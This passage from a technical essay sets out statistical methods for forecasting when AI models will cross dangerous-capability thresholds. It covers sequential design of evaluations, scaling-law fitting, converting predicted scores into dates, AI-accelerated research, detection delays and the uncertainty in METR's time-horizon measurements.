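The rule selects B. Its window extends 1.6 on each side of the threshold, so a result exactly on the threshold would be worth 1.6², or 2.56, and a result equal to the prediction would be worth 2.20. The average over all possible results is 1.72. Candidate A is closer to the threshold, but its window extends only 0.4, so a result exactly on the threshold would be worth only 0.16. Candidate C has the widest window, but its result has a 31% chance of falling inside, because it would have to be at least half a standard deviation above the prediction. D's result has a 4% chance of falling inside its window.

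Other rules would select the other candidates. A rule that tests the candidate with the largest standard deviation selects C. Expected improvement selects D if the best score so far is 1.0. A rule that tests the candidate most likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold selects A, but testing A would achieve little. With test noise of 0.3, one evaluation would reduce the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.17 at A, compared with 0.80 to 0.28 at B.

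Bect and colleagues compared such rules on a standard engineering problem, a system with two uncertain inputs that fails about 0.4% of the time. After ten initial runs, the 2008 rule with κ = 2 needed an average of 17 more to estimate the failure probability to within 10% of the value from 30,000 random runs. The rule that selects A in the example needed 21. The best rule needed 16, but it takes more computation because it calculates how each possible run would change the classification of every other point. To get within 1%, the 2008 rule needed about 37 added runs. A rule that spread its runs almost evenly needed about 80 on average, and in 17% of trials it had not reached that accuracy after 200.

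Two variations suit AI evaluations. Letham and colleagues adapt the method to pass-or-fail results, such as the result of a single attempt at a task. They developed it for experiments on human perception, such as finding the faintest sound a person can hear. They also found that simple rules choose too many points at the edges of the input range, where the emulator has data on only one side. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) presents a method that labels each candidate in a finite list as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The undetermined label resembles OpenAI's position when it cannot rule out a crossing, and a developer could use the label to decide which models need a full evaluation.

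### Deciding which training runs to continue

Sequential design can also reduce the compute needed to fit the scaling law that serves as an emulator's mean function. In earlier work, Schram and colleagues used disagreement between fits to choose which model to train next. Their later paper, *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, addresses how to choose which partly trained models to keep training.

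One starting point is successive halving, which trains a group of models for a short time, drops the worst performers, divides the next share of the budget among the rest, and repeats. Because small models improve quickly and then level off, the first round can drop a large model that would eventually do better.

Schram and colleagues therefore added a multitask Gaussian process, which links the learning curves much as in their earlier work. Its kernel favours curves that decay roughly exponentially. When the small models' losses start to level off, the process uses their curves to predict the larger models' losses. The algorithm then keeps the models with the lowest predicted final loss instead of the lowest current loss.

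The tests used synthetic learning curves and 90 real ones from nanoGPT models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Compared with plain successive halving, the Gaussian process lowered the best loss by an average of up to 2.84% on real curves and 5.47% on synthetic ones. These averages include only the trials in which plain halving missed the best available model, so they overstate the typical benefit. Dividing the budget equally among all the models did much worse when the budget was small. With 20 real models and the smaller of two budgets, the best loss was 11.5% higher than with plain halving.

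The largest saving that Schram and colleagues report is 98.7% of the computation needed for exhaustive training. Their budget was 10¹⁹ operations, while training all 20 models fully takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ on average. They set the budget in advance, so plain halving saves exactly the same amount, and none of the saving is due to the Gaussian process.

The Gaussian process could improve the results from that budget, but the evidence is mixed. The best loss with it was 0.59 above what full training would have achieved, compared with 0.67 for plain halving. But the scaling law was no more accurate overall. The version with the Gaussian process was closer to the law from fully training the same models in all three comparisons at the larger budget, and further from it in all three at the smaller one. The differences were small relative to the variation between trials. A developer who only wants to estimate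 a scaling law using little compute could reasonably use successive halving without an emulator.

### Choosing runs for a distant target

Successive halving looks for the best model within a budget, whereas a forecaster wants the runs that are most informative about a model beyond that budget. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the forecaster's problem with a method called SL2, which uses scaling-law formulas instead of a Gaussian process but chooses runs in a similar way.

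At each step, SL2 fits the formula from 64 different starting points. Many of the fits match the existing results about equally well but give different predictions for large models. SL2 groups fits with similar predictions, then measures two kinds of uncertainty about the large models: disagreement between groups, and uncertainty about the constants within each group. For each run within budget, it estimates how much the result would reduce the sum of these two uncertainties. It divides this reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4, so a more expensive run has to be more informative to get the same score. It then selects the run with the highest score.

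Li and colleagues tested SL2 on 65 formulas in eight tasks. The table shows results for four of the tasks after each method had spent 10% of the cost of all the available runs. A score of 1 means the method predicted the large models' results perfectly, 0 means it did no better than predicting their average, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Scaling law for | Random runs | Cheapest runs | SL2 | All runs |
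|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and data | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Training with limited unique data | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Models that use only some parameters per token | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Learning rate and batch size | −0.33 | −0.80 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

On every task, SL2 matched or beat the fit to all the runs by the end of its budget. The budget was 10% of the full cost for six tasks and 50% for the other two, where costs varied less between runs. A subset can do better than the full set because the formulas are only approximately right. Hundreds of runs on small models may pull the formulas' constants toward values that fit small models well and large ones badly.

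Fits to the half of the runs that used more compute scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for the other half and 0.79 for SL2, so avoiding low-compute runs was not enough to match SL2. The low score for learning rate and batch size also shows that good selection cannot make a forecast accurate when the formulas extrapolate poorly. Li and colleagues add that SL2 may be less reliable if performance changes abruptly at a scale beyond the pilot runs and the formula does not allow for it.

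### Using the method on capability tests

Researchers have begun to apply sequential design to AI evaluations, mostly to learn more about models that already exist. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) treats evaluation as a repeated choice of which model to test and on which task. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to choose which of a model's capabilities to score next, because each score requires hundreds of new tasks. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) choose individual test questions with a surrogate model that needs little compute and can be smaller than the model under test. They estimated performance more accurately than standard practice does, and with less data.

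The boundary rule is most useful when the threshold crossing lies within the range evaluators can test. On AISI's cyber tasks, for example, frontier models reached an 8-hour time horizon somewhere between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. To locate that point, an evaluator could use the rule to choose which token budgets in that range to test. A developer could also use it to choose which saved checkpoints of a training run to test, instead of testing at every doubling of effective compute.

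Forecasting the first crossing is harder because every existing model is still below the threshold. The predicted score and the uncertainty are then usually both highest for the newest model with the largest token budget, so the rule recommends a test that evaluators would run anyway. SL2's approach fits the problem better because it separates the runs that evaluators can do from the region that matters. But it can only choose among existing models and checkpoints, and their results may not help much in predicting the score of a model with a hundred times more compute.

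There may also be too few results to start sequential selection. Bect and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of ten initial runs per input, which would mean 30 runs for an emulator with compute, data and elicitation effort as inputs.

Sequential design also makes a wrong emulator more dangerous, because the emulator determines what data the evaluator collects. Bect and colleagues caution that estimates of the kernel settings may be poor when most runs cluster around a boundary. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives an example from tests of AI judges, language models that rate other models' answers. With a suitable statistical model, adaptive selection matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 81–88% less budget. Another statistical model fit one judge poorly, because that judge's ratings of some items clustered at both ends of the scale. Adaptive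 selection concentrated on those items, and the 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13–23% of trials.

The same thing can happen with a straight-line forecast. In the earlier example of a slightly bent curve, a line fitted to 30 evenly spread tests had a stated standard deviation of 0.28 and an error of 0.86. If the evaluator trusts the line and chooses tests to minimise the stated uncertainty, the best plan is 20 tests at the top of the range and 10 at the bottom. The stated standard deviation falls to 0.16, but the error is still 0.80, which is about five standard deviations instead of three. Without tests in the middle, the evaluator also cannot detect the bend.

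An evaluator who allowed for a bend would put 14 of the 30 tests in the middle of the range. The forecast would then be right on average, but its standard deviation would be 0.93. The two plans differ only in what the evaluator assumed before testing, so reserving part of the budget for tests that the preferred emulator would not choose is sensible.

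## From a fitted curve to a crossing date

To turn an emulator's predicted score into a date, a forecaster has to know when developers will have the compute and at what score the danger begins. These are the third and fourth premises, and a good fit to past results supports neither.

### The first time above the threshold

Let x(t) be the input at time t, f(x(t)) the capability at that time, and h the threshold. The crossing date is

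T = the earliest t at which f(x(t)) ≥ h

If capability is above the threshold on some date, it must have reached the threshold by then. Therefore

P(T ≤ t) ≥ P(f(x(t)) ≥ h)

The left side is the chance of having crossed the threshold by time t, and the right side is the chance of being above it at time t. They differ by the chance that capability reached the threshold earlier and then fell back. The two are equal if capability cannot fall, for example if f is the best score of any model trained so far. Curves drawn from an ordinary Gaussian process can fall, so an emulator's probability of being above the threshold at time t is only a lower bound on the probability of having crossed it by then.

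In the three-evaluation example, a threshold of 50% success is zero in log-odds. Suppose compute grows by 0.6 decades a year (a decade is a factor of ten), which is about fourfold, and start the clock at the last tested model, with 10²⁶ operations. The two versions of the emulator then give these chances of being above the threshold:

| Months after last tested model | Log₁₀ compute | Straight-line mean | Constant mean |
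|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 26.25 | 36% | 12% |
| 10 | 26.5 | 62% | 20% |
| 20 | 27 | 77% | 20% |
| 40 | 28 | 91% | 12% |
| 80 | 30 | over 99% | 9% |

With the straight-line mean, the predicted curve crosses the threshold at 26.35, about seven months after the last test. With the constant mean, the predicted curve peaks at a success rate of 38% and never crosses, but some of the curves that are possible under the constant-mean emulator do. The chance that capability is above the threshold peaks at about 22% after 15 months and then declines. The chance that it has crossed at some point cannot decline, and after 80 months it is at least 29%. This is because the emulator's predictions for months 15 and 80 are almost independent, so the chance that capability is below the threshold in both months is about 0.78 × 0.91, or 71%.

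If compute kept growing forever, the chance of a crossing under the constant mean would approach 100%. Far from the data, the possible curves fluctuate around their mean and rise through the threshold on average about once every 15 orders of magnitude of compute. A forecast that a capability will "never" arrive should therefore state the date through which it applies.

Finding the exact distribution of T usually requires simulation. The analyst draws thousands of complete curves from the emulator, follows each one along the input path, and records when it first reaches the threshold. The share of curves that do not reach the threshold before the end date is the estimated chance of no crossing.

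### From an error in the score to an error in the date

There is a useful approximation for the middle of the distribution. Let t* be the time when the predicted curve crosses, f′ its slope there, and g the growth rate of the input. Near t*, predicted capability rises by f′g a year. If the true curve differs from the prediction by an error e, it crosses when

f′g (T − t*) + e = 0, so T = t* − e/(f′g)

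If e has standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the date is therefore

sd(T) ≈ s / (f′g)

With the straight-line mean, s at the crossing is 0.51 in log-odds and the curve rises by 1.40 per decade. The date's standard deviation is 0.51/(1.40 × 0.6) = 0.61 years, or about seven months. If the curve were half as steep, the same error in the score would shift the date by twice as much.

The approximation treats s as constant, but in the example it rises from 0.29 at the last test to 1.12 one decade later. A normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of seven months has its 90th percentile at 16 months. Under the emulator, the probability of being above the threshold doesn't reach 90% until 39 months. The true 90th percentile of the crossing date is at most 39 months, because some curves cross the threshold and then fall back below it, but the late tail is clearly longer than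 in the approximation.

The approximation also treats the slope as known. Estimating the line together with the Gaussian process, as in the earlier calculation that gave a standard deviation of 3.39 at 10²⁸, gives a slope of 1.25 with a standard deviation of 1.0. That leaves an 11% chance that the long-run trend is flat or falling, in which case capability may never cross the threshold. Because of that chance, the average crossing date has no finite value, and the analyst should report percentiles instead.

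Also, a crossing can happen only when a developer finishes a new model. If the next model is trained with 10²⁶·⁵ operations and is ready after ten months, the straight-line emulator gives a 62% chance that it is above the threshold. A crossing at seven months is impossible, because no new model exists then.

### How fast the inputs grow

The calculation so far assumes that compute grows at a known rate of g decades (factors of ten) per year. If the predicted curve crosses the threshold Δ decades of compute beyond the last test, it does so after Δ/g years, so a given percentage error in g causes about the same percentage error in that time. For the near forecast, a standard deviation of 25% in g contributes 1.8 months, which raises the total standard deviation only from 7.3 to 7.5 months if the errors are independent.

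The same 25% matters more for a distant threshold. The straight-line emulator predicts 90% success after 44 months, and the 25% contributes 11 months at that point. The third premise is therefore fairly safe for a company forecasting its next model, but much weaker for a regulator forecasting several years ahead.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how much the input path can matter. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which themselves need compute. After a short adjustment, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of the compute spent on experiments. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive

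growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but were trained in nearly the same way. The logarithm of time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and call the evidence limited.

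They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

### When AI speeds up its own development

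Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out research labour, whether human or AI. An appendix adds human staff and finds that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. OpenAI's staff grows by only 60% a year in that calculation, and AI agents could increase the supply of research labour much faster.

That may already be happening at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks,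 the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

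If METR is right, the constant c in Whitfill and colleagues' rule has changed, at least at Anthropic, because capability growth has sped up without a matching rise in compute growth. In that case, forecasters cannot use a ratio from 2019–2025 to convert a compute projection into dates, though capability growth could still slow when compute growth falls.

The size of the acceleration is hard to estimate even from public scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributes the change to a new kind of model, reasoning models, rather than to a feedback loop. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* fits two straight lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimated speedup depends on where the first line ends. The rate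 of progress increases by a factor of 1.86 if that line ends at Claude Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 4.28 if it ends at Opus 4.6, the next version. Covering the same distance to a threshold would take more than twice as long under the first estimate as under the second.

A one-off doubling is easy to include. If x stands for effective compute and g doubles, the example's crossing moves from seven months to three and a half. Feedback is harder, because g then depends on the capability that the forecaster is trying to predict. Suppose effective compute grows at 0.6 decades a year now and the rate doubles with every decade gained:

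dx/dt = 0.6 × 2^(x − 26)

The time needed to gain Δ decades is then (1 − 2^(−Δ)) / (0.6 ln 2) years. The predicted curve reaches 50% success after 6.3 months instead of 7.1, but it reaches 90% after 23 months instead of 44. Under this equation every threshold, however high, is less than 29 months away. Something would limit growth before then, but the forecaster would need to know what it is and when it would take effect.

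Feedback also links errors that the earlier calculation treated as independent. A model that turns out better than predicted is closer to the threshold and speeds up work on its successor, so crossings that were already early come even earlier. The analyst can simulate this by advancing each curve a month at a time and setting the next month's growth from the capability reached so far. This requires a rule for how growth depends on capability, and researchers disagree about that rule.

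Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output, because compute for training and experiments does not speed up too. She thinks the necessary speed-up in labour may be about tenfold after several months of faster progress, when the easier ideas are gone. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making employees four times as productive would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Its author considered such a productivity gain very unlikely but, if convinced of it, would have moved the median date for automated coding from four years away to 1.3 years away.

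Whether progress keeps accelerating is a separate question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop that could sustain the acceleration into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger. The second could still fail if researchers run short of compute for experiments, and he concludes that continued acceleration could "go either way".

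Even forecasters who model this loop can put too little probability on rapid change. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group says that under its most aggressive forecast from August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Its members now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Its most bullish member had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

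### Where the danger begins

A model may reach the threshold score before it is dangerous in practice. Cyber challenges have clear goals and no active defenders, and someone who answers virology questions well may still fail in a laboratory. A model may also become dangerous before it reaches the score. An attacker who can fail repeatedly with little consequence doesn't need a 50% success rate. At 10% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

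Attacks also combine skills that evaluators test separately. Duvenaud worked with a team at Anthropic on sabotage tests (*Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, 2024). The team tried to set limits for combinations of hacking, planning and social engineering, but could not justify them. It then measured success in single interactions, simulated hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use, and worked backwards to a threshold. This ties the threshold to a stated amount of harm, but Duvenaud says the tests still did not show exactly where to set it. The AI Futures Project had a similar difficulty with time horizons. Its forecasters say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

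In the example with the straight-line mean, the date depends heavily on the success rate at which the danger begins:

| Danger begins at a success rate of | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4 months before the last tested model |
| 50% | 7 months after |
| 70% | 20 months after |
| 90% | 44 months after |

An analyst can give the threshold its own distribution. If it is normal, with standard deviation s_h, and independent of the error in the curve, the approximation becomes

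sd(T) ≈ √(s² + s_h²) / (f′g)

If the threshold is centred on 50% success with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so that it probably lies between 27% and 73%, the standard deviation of the crossing date rises from 7 to 16 months. The median stays at 7 months, but the chance that the last tested model is already dangerous rises from 4% to 31%. A developer who treats the threshold as exact would miss most of that risk, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce it. Only evidence about harm, such as studies of how much a model helps novices or records of real misuse, can narrow the uncertainty about the threshold.

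A company can also move its threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects the developer to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically has not. Anyone forecasting official declarations has to predict these decisions too.

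### The delay before anyone notices

Evaluators may discover a crossing late or miss it altogether. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this with a single scale of danger, y, that rises as AI improves. Tests detect each level of danger at some rate, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level detected. If the rate is a constant k above the threshold y*, the chance that they have noticed the crossing is

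1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

Their first example uses a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. The average delay is 0.5 steps with sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with tests a quarter as sensitive. With the less sensitive tests, evaluators also miss the crossing entirely almost 10% of the time.

The result is much worse if evaluators have few tests for dangers just beyond the threshold. When sensitivity drops sharply at 6, the weaker set of tests misses the crossing 40% of the time. The average delay falls to 1.27 steps, but only because it excludes missed crossings. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings. The model assumes no false alarms, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that k is difficult to estimate from real evaluations. The numbers are therefore illustrative, but they show why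 evaluators should build harder tests before any model can pass them.

In the three-evaluation example, effective compute grows by 0.6 decades a year, so it doubles every six months. If a developer tests at each doubling, the next test comes an average of three months after the crossing, and a full evaluation takes about another month. If each test independently has a 30% chance of missing the crossing, repeat tests add an average of 2.6 months. The estimated delay from crossing to detection is nearly seven months, so the expected detection date is about twice as far away as the crossing.

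Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, a model crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its public August report that the speed-up was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

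Nearly four months later, evaluators with unusual access could say only that a crossing was plausible. A company may have been using a model internally for months by the time it announces a crossing. METR avoids part of this delay by dating each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

### Reporting the forecast

A single date leaves out most of this uncertainty, and a symmetrical error bar misrepresents it. In August, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave the arrival of automated coding a median date of January 2030, with a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. The 10th percentile is less than three years before the median, while the 90th is more than 40 years after it.

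The forecast should also state the chance of no crossing before a fixed end date. Suppose an analyst considers the straight-line and constant means equally likely and sets the end date at 80 months. The chance of a crossing by then is at least 64% but well below 90%. The 90th percentile requested in METR's template for the European Code therefore falls after the end date, and the analyst should say so instead of inventing a date.

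For planning safeguards, an early percentile is more useful than the median. If each month without necessary safeguards is nine times as bad as each month of having them too early, the expected loss is lowest when they are ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast crossing date. In this mixed forecast, that is about two months after the last tested model, even before adding uncertainty about the threshold. If the safeguards take six months to install, the developer needed to start four months before that model existed.

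## Error bars in practice: METR's time horizons

The fifth premise is that a forecast's stated error covers the real sources of error. METR's time horizons are the best test of this because METR publishes its data and code, and several outsiders have repeated the analysis with different assumptions. The tasks are mostly ordinary software work, not dangerous work. But METR's example cyber threshold is a time horizon of eight hours, so errors in measuring horizons would carry over to a forecast of when a model crosses it.

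### From passes and failures to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used from January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR pays professionals to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of tasks, METR had to use an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Each model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.

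METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two constants:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, a model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. It succeeds on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour ones.

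The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family. Without this weighting, a family of 20 near-identical tasks would count 20 times as much as a single unrelated task. Until March 2026, the fit also included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR describes as a mistake. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models.

### The November 2026 figures

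*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time converts an error in a horizon into an error in a date. If a horizon is overestimated by a factor of two, every later crossing on the trend comes one doubling time later than forecast, or 3.6 months at the current rate. A working month (167 hours) is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week, so the trend reaches it about seven months after the models that reached a week. At the long-run rate METR gave in January 2026, one doubling every six to seven months, the same step takes about 13 months.

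### What the bootstrap measures

METR calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data, records the horizon, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

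The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had used a different set of similar tasks. METR calculates it as if the human times were exact and the logistic curve were correct. Even so, METR says the intervals have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the horizon paper's main authors writes in the same note that they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

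In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite, and the new horizons mostly fell within the old intervals. This is only modest evidence that the intervals are well calibrated, because both sets of estimates used the same procedure for human times and the same form of curve. The new estimates could also change the trend while staying inside wide intervals, as Costa's steeper link between the two versions suggests.

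### Why intervals widen as models improve

Intervals widen when a model can do nearly everything in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly the result for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, overtook a forecast made in January. Cotra gives the model's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the suite were longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

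A rough calculation shows why 19 tasks are too few. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon succeeds on 60% of them. If repeated attempts at a task always gave the same result, 19 tasks would measure the success rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the data could hardly distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one.

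Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Adding more tasks would therefore narrow the error bars more than adding attempts at the same tasks.

The upper end of the interval is especially poorly determined, because only failures on long tasks can limit it. Opus 4.6 never solved five of the 19 longest tasks. Each bootstrap sample has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given task family, so if those five tasks belonged to five different families, about a quarter of the samples would omit three or more of them. In those samples, the fitted curve falls very slowly and may not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite.

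By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates. METR has therefore reduced the error from having too few long tasks but increased the error from uncertain human times. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would address both problems, but it would be very expensive.

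### What the interval leaves out

In March 2026, METR refitted its data in various reasonable ways to see how much the results depended on the analysis. It concluded that the choice of tasks was still the largest source of uncertainty, and most alternatives gave horizons within the published intervals. But most of the alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, and many raised the 80% horizons, so they were not spread evenly around the original estimates.

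The logistic curve accounts for part of this. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even trivial ones. A curve with a 9-hour horizon and a β of 0.95 gives a 0.25% chance of failing a one-minute task, while a curve with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 gives a 1.9% chance. A few failures on easy tasks therefore make the second curve fit much better, and its shallower slope lengthens the estimated 50% horizon.

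METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Fixing a bug in some easy tasks could therefore lower a model's estimated 50% horizon even though the model passed more tasks.

METR then tried curves with thicker tails, a built-in failure rate of 0.5%, and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also compared how well each method predicted a family of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each one.

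METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two constants as the 50% horizon, so a result on a very hard task can change it. METR has said that it would prefer a more flexible curve but doesn't have enough tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra constants. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with fewer than 1% of them faulty.

Public tasks are another possible source of error, because a model may have seen the answers in training. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks usually changes a 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, though, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks that involve optimisation. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, because Anthropic told METR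 it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems generally. A developer with an eight-hour threshold would conclude that the model had crossed it if the estimate included all the tasks, but not if it included only the private ones.

Errors that mainly affect the newest models also distort the trend. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, a doubling time of 3.5 months. If the latest horizon should have been 35% lower and the earlier one was correct, horizons would have grown 3.9-fold, a doubling time of 4.6 months.

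### How long the tasks take people

METR's March note singles out the human times, which its author feels least certain about. People vary a lot in how long they take. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

Random errors of this kind don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Some tasks are in that group because their recorded times happened to be too high, so on average the longest tasks are shorter than their labels. A model that solves them gets too high a horizon. METR first tried treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

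METR then used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added extra random errors to the task lengths, refitted the curves, and recorded how much the horizons grew as the errors increased. It then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no error, although nobody has observed data with so little noise. The correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

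*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole analysis, including the doubling time. This widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Counting them raises horizons by 28–47%, since a person who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. This correction works in the opposite direction to the one for random errors, so an analyst who made only one of them could end up further from the truth.

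The doubling time depends on ratios between horizons, so if every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But if the percentage error grew with task length, the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger professionals to harder tasks, which is impossible to test with the public data. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar concern that missing measurements for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

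### Human time and difficulty for a model

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible one:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

The constant α is the model's ability, β is a slope shared by all models, and f is a smooth curve that may rise at varying rates but never falls. They estimated f from 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. A second version also lets each task be harder or easier than average for its length, and accounts for the close agreement between repeated attempts.

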